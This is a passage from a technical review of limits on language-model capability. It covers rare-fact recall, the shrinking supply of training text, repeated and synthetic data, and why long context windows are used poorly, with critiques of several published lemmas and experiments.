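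Another collection of web text would probably not have filled the gaps, because questions with few relevant documents in one dataset tended to have few in others. Across five public datasets, the rankings of questions by number of relevant documents had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The estimate extends a straight line fitted to models released by 2022, which were trained on far less text than recent ones.

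Mohsin and colleagues credit Kandpal and colleagues with finding that GPT-4's factual precision falls below 40 percent for people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 10 views a day. Kandpal and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or examine page views, so their work does not support this figure.

### Rare facts in recent models

Testing the best models on common facts no longer reveals much, because they increasingly give the same standard answers (*Blind Men and the Elephant*, 2026). Researchers therefore now test rarer facts. A widely used test is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They wrote questions with a single indisputable answer and chose them to be difficult for GPT-4. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered fewer than 40 percent of the 4,326 questions correctly.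 Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, these scores do not show how often the models fail on ordinary ones.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned version of SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions according to *Thomson* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models tested without tools. With tools such as search, performance was nearly perfect. A model that can look up an answer does not need to have learned it, so search largely makes up for the shortage of examples on questions like these, with short, easily checked answers.

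The main score on this test, F1, gives some credit for abstaining. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and the rest wrong scores 50 percent. If it abstains on 40 of the questions it got wrong, it scores 62.5 percent. At that point, any guess with more than a 31 percent chance of being right still raises its expected score, so F1 reduces the incentive to guess without removing it. Models also differ in how readily they answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests models with and without search, found that Claude models seem to favour accuracy on the questions they attempt over the total number they get right.

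A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, so a wrong answer from memory does not always mean that the model has seen too few examples. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, including two that asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without first writing out their reasoning.

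Rare facts were slightly less likely to be stored and much harder to recall. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Facts from the least-visited fifth of pages | Facts from the most-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Reasoning helped most with rare facts, even though the questions needed no multi-step inference. Across the models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they had not stored. Some of the frequency effect that Kandpal and colleagues measured may therefore have come from models failing to recall facts they had stored. If so, extra inference compute can partly make up for a shortage of training examples.

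The test may overstate how many facts a model has stored, because the preceding passage, typically about 100 words long, can help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia is also a prominent source, so developers are likely to include even its least-visited pages in training. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is much rarer, and a model cannot recover it by reasoning if the training text leaves it out.

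## What happens when new training text runs short

More text would teach a model more rare facts, but the supply of published text is limited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 percent while the compute used for training quadruples. If both trends continue, developers will eventually have more compute than they can use on new text. They can then train on the same text again, change the training method, or have models write more text.

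### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They expected only 10 to 40 percent of web text to be good enough for training, but they counted the usable text several times because models can train on it more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

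The largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032. The forecast assumes about 20 tokens per parameter. The date moves to 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter, and to 2025 with 100 times as many.

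Researchers first forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can work better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

A table of training sets by Epoch AI, which runs to August 2025, partly supports the 2024 forecast. Growth of 2.4-fold from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would give 36 trillion a year later, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3 in April 2025. But Moonshot used only 16 trillion for Kimi K2 that July, and Zhipu used 23 trillion for GLM 4.5 in August. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this may be a poor estimate, because it is over six times the figure for the smaller model OpenAI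 released the same day. Even 36 trillion tokens is only 12 percent of the estimated effective stock. Developers of some of the largest closed models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, have not reported how much text they used, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to the limit.

Models could keep improving for a while after the stock of text is used up. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still improve by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would normally bring, before levelling off. The corrected Chinchilla constants also imply that further improvement is possible. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and an excess loss of about 0.021 nats. A larger model can remove the 0.012 nats due to limited model size, but not the 0.009 due to limited text. These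 estimates are rough because they extrapolate to over 200 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

Some languages and subjects are already short of text. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web has less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, under half of Llama 3's training set. For Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, a filtered web collection may hold only about 100 million tokens, as Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues noted in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also describes high-quality code, mathematics and medical text as scarce. Text from a language with more data can partly make up for a shortage in another, according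 to work cited in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, but training on them would violate users' privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

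### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same data. They assume that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, adding up these shrinking values gives the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

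effective data = U + U R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses value. After 15 repeats, another pass is worth e^(-1), or 37 percent, of the first.

For four passes, R is 3 and 15(1 − e^(-0.2)) is 2.7. Adding the first pass gives 3.7U.

| Passes | Effective data | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
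| 2 | 2.0 U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 8% |
| No limit | 16 U | 0% |

By this formula, repeating a trillion tokens can never help more than training on 16 trillion new ones. But the first few repeats work almost as well as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

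These measurements don't fit a theory of the scaling exponent in which the only limit is the prediction horizon, or one in which it is the number of training steps. If the prediction horizon were the only limit, even the second pass over the text should help little, and if training steps were the only limit, the fortieth should help about as much as the first. A model may be limited at first by training steps, and by the amount of text only after several passes.

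Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra parameters shrinks faster than the benefit of extra passes over the same text, so most additional compute should go into passes. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size trained with the same compute. Mixing Python code into the training text helped about as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tasks that involved no code.

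The formula cannot describe overfitting, in which a model learns the particulars of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. According to the formula, more passes never do harm, but in some runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss on new text started rising midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out of their fit. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) mentions newer laws that reproduce the fall and later rise of the loss. The paper also describes early experiments in which repeating only a small part of the training text made models worse, so the table applies only when the whole text repeats.

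Repeating examples can be better than adding new ones in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of updates, several passes over a few examples of long reasoning can work better than one pass over many. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the language, so this finding may not apply to the main run.

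### Getting more from each token

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go with limited text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text as many times as helped. With the usual settings, larger models eventually overfitted, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

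Kim and colleagues' main remedy is weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The two largest models needed a setting of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. The loss then fell with every increase in model size and seemed to be approaching 3.43 nats. The excess above that level shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, much faster than the 1/N^0.34 in the Chinchilla fit. Their exponent is uncertain because they fitted a curve with three constants to only four model sizes.

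Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text with different random starting points and data orders, then averaged the scores the models gave each token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The researchers suggest that separately trained models learn different features of the same text.

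| Method | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | Text the usual method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 460 million |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Among the models actually trained, the best single model was worth 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times as much.

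The gains were similar with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted data exponent was 0.23 to 0.24 for every method. Better training therefore seems to have the same effect as multiplying the amount of text, without changing how fast returns diminish. A fivefold multiplier removes about a third of the excess loss, but halving what remains still takes about 19 times as much text. Llama 3's training set was over 9,000 times larger than the largest in these experiments, so nobody knows whether the multiplier would be the same at that scale.

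Kim and colleagues report an even larger gain from continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The gain depends on running several models at once, because a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens scored 35.8 percent. The model trained on 73 billion tokens also used the original settings, without the researchers' improvements.

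Diffusion language models offer another way to train on scarce text. They learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, rather than predicting tokens from left to right. In a ten-token sentence, a left-to-right model always predicts a given token from the same preceding ones. A diffusion model may see any combination of the other nine tokens, so it can predict that token from 2^9 = 512 different contexts, and each pass over the sentence can use a new one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which compares 100 models of each kind, attributes the advantage of diffusion models on repeated text to this variety.

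Random masking can also help ordinary left-to-right models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added it to training without changing the architecture or the inference compute, and estimate that the benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. To describe training on repeated data, they also needed a scaling law in which model size and the amount of text interact, because additive laws like Chinchilla's fitted much worse.

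### Text written by models

In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. In *Nature* that year, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when models train indiscriminately on earlier models' output, rare events disappear and the output becomes narrower. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this effect, which researchers call model collapse.

Sampling alone can erase rare information when models train on other models' output. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 concerns some rare event. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 statements, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of them mentions the event is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent, and if none does, no later model can recover it. If every generation repeats the process, the chance that the event has vanished is 53 percent after two generations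 and 84 percent after ten. According to the long-tail theory, the items a large model has yet to learn are rare ones like this.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurs if each generation adds its output to the real data instead of replacing them. Estimating an average illustrates the difference. Suppose each generation draws the same number of new samples centred on the previous estimate:

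- If the next estimate uses only the new samples, every generation adds the same sampling error. After ten generations, the expected squared error is ten times what it was after the first.
- If the next estimate uses all the samples so far, the samples from generation k make up only 1/k of the total, so they add only 1/k² as much squared error. The total after ten generations is 1.55 times the first error, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

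Keeping the real data prevents collapse in this example, but the estimate is still worse with the generated samples than with the real samples alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result for generative models, in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* cites critics who argue that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups. Developers can keep the human text they already have, so the more practical question is whether adding generated text helps.

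Kim and colleagues found that adding model-generated text to the training data can lower a model's loss, even when the model that generated the text is no larger. They used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text instead, the new model reached 3.36. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage while using an eighth of the compute at inference.

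The generated text cannot hold more information about the world than the original text, but a single training run doesn't extract everything from the original. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself, much like an ensemble. If that is right, the benefit should run out once training has extracted all it can from the original text.

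An outside check can add information that the original text lacked. A proof checker can reject a false proof and a test can reject a faulty program, so the text that remains is more reliable than the model's unfiltered output. Reinforcement learning also relies on such checks. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems and was trained entirely on synthetic data. In 2024 they were less sure that synthetic data would help as much with ordinary prose, which is harder to check.

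### Training a heavily trained model further

Developers often continue training an existing model on specialised text, or enlarge it and train it further, instead of starting again. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the more text a model has already seen, the less it gains from this. They ran over 450 experiments on models of up to about a billion parameters and fitted the loss with

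L = A D1^(−α1) D2^(−α2 + α3 ln D1) + E

where D1 is the number of tokens in the original training and D2 the number in the further training. More original training lowers the loss at the start, but it also makes the exponent for D2 smaller. For models that they doubled in size by copying the layers, α2 was 0.119 and α3 was 0.003. The exponent is then about 0.050 after 10 billion original tokens and 0.036 after a trillion. In the first case, doubling the further training removes 3.4 percent of the loss that depends on text, and in the second it removes 2.5 percent.

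Liew and Kato enlarged models from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and compared a base model trained on 74 billion tokens with one trained on 9 billion. After 148 billion tokens of further training, the enlarged model from the 74-billion-token base had a loss only 0.008 nats lower than the other. After 258 billion, the gap had halved to 0.004 nats, with an error of about 0.0015 on each loss.

A well-trained model also has less left to learn, so some slowdown would be normal. Liew and Kato tested this explanation with a formula that depends only on the total, D1 + D2. For further training on code, its typical error was 0.021, compared with 0.0016 for their own formula. This is evidence against the simpler explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a token of web text doesn't necessarily teach a model as much about code as a token of code does. They also found larger gradients in heavily trained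 models, which may mean these models are harder to adjust.

Their formula implies that more original training eventually becomes a disadvantage. The lines for different values of D1 cross when ln D2 = α1/α3. With the published constants for doubled models, this happens at about 4 trillion tokens. That figure is almost meaningless because α3 is rounded to 0.003, and values from 0.0025 to 0.0035 put the crossing anywhere between 60 billion and 1,300 trillion tokens. Liew and Kato looked for the crossing with very long training runs and found no clear evidence of it.

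With enough training text, training a larger model from scratch can be better than enlarging an existing one. Liew and Kato estimate that, for a model with 100 billion parameters, enlarging is the better choice up to about 13 trillion training tokens. Many developers already train on more text than that, but the estimate is extrapolated from models a hundredth of that size.

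## Why long inputs are used badly

A model can use information that was not in its training text if a user puts it into the input. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, limits how much fits. Many models now have windows of more than 100,000 tokens, but they often use only part of them well.

The usual test hides one sentence, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. The question and the needle often share words, so a model can find the needle by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. In one example, the needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House and the question is who has been to Dresden, so the model has to know where the opera house is. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o fell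 from 99.3 to 69.7 percent.

A model's effective context is the longest input it can use at a stated level of accuracy. Modarressi and colleagues require 85 percent of the model's score on short inputs. By that standard, GPT-4o has an effective context of about 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its context window. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) uses an easier standard and reports 64,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, half its window.

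Mohsin and colleagues call this gap a "mathematical necessity". They give a lemma for each of three causes: training rarely involves distant tokens, signals of position fade with distance, and longer inputs spread attention over more tokens.

### Distant positions are rare in training

A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the greatest distance. Even if every training text filled a window of that size, only a quarter of all pairs would be more than 1,024 tokens apart. Many texts are shorter, so the actual share is lower. Mohsin and colleagues put it below 20 percent for SlimPajama, a large collection of web text.

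Their Lemma 2 concludes that attention to distant tokens stays close to its untrained state. If p is the probability that a distant position contributes to the training signal, the parameters involved change by at most

ηTCp

after T training steps, where η is the step size and C limits the size of each gradient.

The proof splits the gradient into a part that passes through one pair of positions and a part that does not, then drops the second part. Dropping it is a mistake for most of a transformer's parameters. An attention head turns each token into two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. The head uses the same parameters at every position, so training on neighbouring tokens also changes how the model attends to distant ones.

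The bound holds only for parameters that belong to a single position. For example, some models learn a separate vector for each position, and the vector for position 100,000 will stay near its random starting value if few training texts are that long. Even for these parameters, the bound can be loose. With p at 1 percent and a million steps, it allows the equivalent of 10,000 full-sized updates. An upper limit on how far distant attention moves also doesn't prove the lemma's conclusion that nearby attention moves further.

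The proof also has a smaller error that is easy to fix. It limits the average change in the parameters when it should limit the average size of the change. For example, a parameter that moves up by 1 in half of all training runs and down by 1 in the other half has an average change of zero, although it moves every time. Limiting the size of each update fixes this error for position-specific parameters.

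Rare distances could still cause trouble in a model with shared parameters, because it was trained on few examples of them. A method called STRING tests this without retraining by giving distant tokens smaller position numbers, which were common in training. A token 30,000 places back might then count as only 20,000 places back. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), STRING raised the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 17.2 to 26.7 percent at 32,000 tokens but only from 36.7 to 38.0 percent at 4,000, as one would expect if unfamiliar distances were the problem. The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B fit that explanation less well, since the gain was 10 points at 8,000 tokens and 4 points at 32,000.

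So there is reasonable evidence for the cause, though not from the lemma. It also isn't a hard limit, since developers can train on more long texts. (The prediction horizon is a separate limit, which depends on the amount of training text.)

### Position signals and distance

Attention ignores word order unless the model adds information about position. The original transformer did this with sines and cosines of the position, computed at many frequencies. For two tokens Δ places apart, the similarity of their position signals is the average of cos(ωΔ) over the frequencies ω. If the frequencies are evenly spaced over a range of width Ω, as Lemma 3 assumes, the cosines nearly cancel at long distances, and their average is at most about 2/(ΩΔ).

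Real encodings use geometric spacing, in which each frequency is a fixed fraction of the one before. The frequencies typically run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000, so half of them are below 1/100. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, many frequencies spaced this way give an average cosine of about 0.19, while evenly spaced frequencies over the same range would give at most 0.002. The difference comes from the low-frequency components, which have barely turned at that distance.

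According to the lemma, the average also goes to zero as the distance grows. This is false for any fixed set of frequencies, because a finite sum of cosines keeps returning close to its maximum. The proof fails because it contains an error term that vanishes only when the number of frequencies grows without limit.

Most current models use rotary encoding instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair then contributes

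|q| |k| cos(φ + gΔ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, g is the rotation per token and φ is the angle between them before rotation. Mohsin and colleagues write that this dampens scores exponentially with distance. But a cosine goes up and down without dying away, and the model learns φ and the lengths for itself.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any distance, there is a key that receives the most attention when placed at that distance. If queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay with distance. Decay appears when the query and key start out aligned, which is the case the encoding's inventors considered.

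Barbero and colleagues then examined Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Its queries and keys were largest in the slowest components, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. A component that turns 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns only 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which weakens a perfect match by 0.5 percent. A few heads instead used the fastest components, for example to attend to the previous token. These components turn one radian per token, which helps such heads because it spoils the match at other distances.

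Rotary encoding has a different limit from the one in Lemma 3. Over 128,000 tokens, a component that rotates 1/10,000 of a radian per token makes about two full turns, so a query and key that should match can point in opposite directions. Barbero and colleagues prove that, on long enough inputs, a head with a single frequency cannot reliably concentrate on a token with a given meaning wherever it occurs. Llama 3's slowest component rotates about 1/500,000 of a radian per token, or only 15 degrees over the same distance.

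Barbero and colleagues also trained models of 2 billion parameters without rotating the slowest quarter of the components. The loss fell by 0.005 nats on one dataset and hardly changed on another. Those models had windows of only 8,000 tokens, so the predicted benefit for long inputs remains untested. Mohsin and colleagues attribute fading position signals to finite information capacity, but changing the rotation frequencies moves the limit without adding parameters.

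### One relevant token among many

Lemma 4 is correct. Suppose that one relevant token has score s, and that the other tokens have independent random scores X. With N tokens, the exponentials of the irrelevant scores add up to about NM, where M is the average of e^X. After softmax, the relevant token's share of attention is therefore

p = e^s / (e^s + NM)

and solving for s gives the score it needs:

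s = ln N + ln M + ln(p/(1 − p))

If the irrelevant scores follow a standard normal distribution, ln M is 0.5. For half of the attention the last term is zero.

| Tokens in the input | Score needed for 50% of attention | Score needed for 90% | Share of attention if the score stays at 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 1% |
| 1 million | 14.3 | 16.5 | 0.1% |

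If a model's attention scores do not adapt to the length of the input, the relevant token's share of attention falls quickly as the input grows. But the score needed to prevent this rises by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, and the lemma does not rule out a model producing higher scores.

Often the model already scores the relevant token above the rest, but the softmax is too flat for such a long input and spreads most of the attention over the other tokens. Suppose the relevant token scores 6 and a million other tokens have standard normal scores. The highest of those is usually around 4.9, so the relevant token ranks first, but it gets only 0.02 percent of the attention. If the model multiplies every score by 5, the same token usually gets more than 95 percent.

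Scaled softmax multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) used ln n, where n is the number of tokens. This made no significant difference to translation when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translate longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies ln n by a learned number. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 improved needle-in-a-haystack retrieval on inputs longer than those in training, and a factor that grew with position improved it further.

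Researchers disagree about how fast the factor should grow. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites an analysis by Chen and colleagues in which the factor must grow in proportion to ln n. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) derives a slower rate for Gaussian scores, roughly the square root of ln n, and reports that models handled inputs at least 16 times as long as their training inputs. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. The highest-scoring tokens stay mixed together if the factor is too small, and attention collapses onto very few of them if it is too large.

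Multiplying attention scores by a larger factor cannot separate tokens whose scores are equal. If ten misleading passages each score as high as the right one, the right one gets at most an eleventh of the attention. For long inputs, this seems a more serious problem than the need for the score gap to grow with ln N, since a longer document is likely to contain more passages that resemble the answer.

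Sparse attention lets a head attend to only some of the tokens. If the head keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring of a million standard normal distractors, the score the relevant token needs to get half of the attention falls from 14.3 to 10.3. It would fall to 7.4 if the 1,000 were chosen at random, because their scores would be lower on average. If the relevant token's score is too low to be selected, the head can't attend to it at all.

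### The cost of attention

Attention also needs more computation per token as the input grows. In the usual design, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, and applying them to one token takes about 24d² operations. Comparing that token with n earlier ones and combining their values takes about 4nd more operations. These two amounts are equal when n is 6d, or about 49,000 tokens for a model with a width of 8,192. For the last token of a million-token input, attention takes about 20 times as many operations as applying the parameters.

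The number of attention operations grows roughly with the square of the input's length, as it does with the length of a chain of thought. Mohsin and colleagues count this growth among the limits on context, and it restricts the input lengths developers can afford. It does not directly make answers worse, but it may do so indirectly, since the expense discourages training on long texts and so keeps distant positions rare in the training data.

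### Experiments on the causes

Models tend to use evidence at the start and end of a long input well and evidence in the middle badly, an effect that Nelson Liu and colleagues named "lost in the middle". If distance were the main problem, models should do worst with evidence at the very start, which is furthest from a question at the end. Neither rare distances nor fading signals predict the observed pattern, and crowding as described in Lemma 4 does not depend on position.

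In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the evidence as easy to find as possible. They took short problems in arithmetic, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. To check retrieval, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than without filler.

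Replacing the filler with blank spaces reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In one problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model calculated that x2 was 100, but then answered that x3 could not be determined because the value of x2 was missing.

Du and colleagues went on to mask the filler, so that the models could not attend to it at all. Only the distance between evidence and question remained. These are the percentages of correct answers:

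| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so crowding cannot explain these losses. Unfamiliar distances or rotations can.

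In another version, the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance between evidence and question is a poor explanation for this drop, because the two had moved together and position affects rotary scores only through the distance between tokens. However, the added spaces increased both the number of tokens competing for attention and the distance to the start of the prompt. A run of 30,000 spaces is also unlike almost anything in ordinary text.

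The experiments by Du and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that length alone does harm, whatever the distraction. The masked version rules out crowding and the adjacent version largely rules out distance, but no version rules out both, so crowding and distance could together account for all the losses. The models also recited and solved the problems in separate trials, and a model that can repeat the evidence on request may still fail to attend to it while solving the problem.

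One proposed remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it reached without filler. Some extra inference compute could therefore recover most of the loss, provided the model could find the evidence.

The larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and none in adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. But Claude fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent in general knowledge, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it may have stopped answering in the required form. Claude's published figures for adding numbers match those for programming at every length, which suggests a copying error.

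*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues, contrary to Du and colleagues, that models mainly fail to find the evidence rather than to use it. It adapts NoLiMa to inputs of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires models to cite the needle as well as answer, which shows whether a model missed the evidence or misused it. The two positions are compatible because Du and colleagues put the evidence in one block at the start, where it is easy to find, whereas a NoLiMa needle shares hardly any words with the question.

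NoLiMa results also fit the crowding account. When the question and the needle share no words, the needle probably has a smaller lead in score, which disappears at a shorter length. *UNREAL* (2026) varied the filler but always kept the passage with the answer. Passages that a search had found relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew with the number of passages. The filler's similarity to the answer therefore matters as well as its length.

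Crowding and position also appear to be separate obstacles. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), scaled softmax helped models find a hidden passkey in long inputs with almost every position encoding tested, but the choice of encoding still made a large difference.

### Has effective context grown with the window?

The answer depends heavily on the task. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a task from the RULER benchmark in which the model answers a question from a set of documents:

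| Test and model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-1, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| QA-1, Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | |
| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | |

Effective context here means the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85 percent of its score at 4,000 tokens. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both reach 32,000 tokens on QA-1, but on NoLiMa they reach only 8,000 and 4,000 respectively. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on QA-1 also fell only slightly, from 90.4 percent at 4,000 tokens to 88.2 percent at 128,000, although its effective context on NoLiMa was about 8,000.

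For models released up to 2025, effective context had not kept up with the context window on tasks that require more than matching words. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it makes a database for retrieving documents, but the result agrees with the academic tests.

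The Qwen models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how much of a long input the leading models can use. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same NoLiMa questions at 32,000 tokens and beyond. Simple needle tests would be inadequate because a model can pass them by matching words.

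## Where multi-step reasoning breaks down and what extra computation buys

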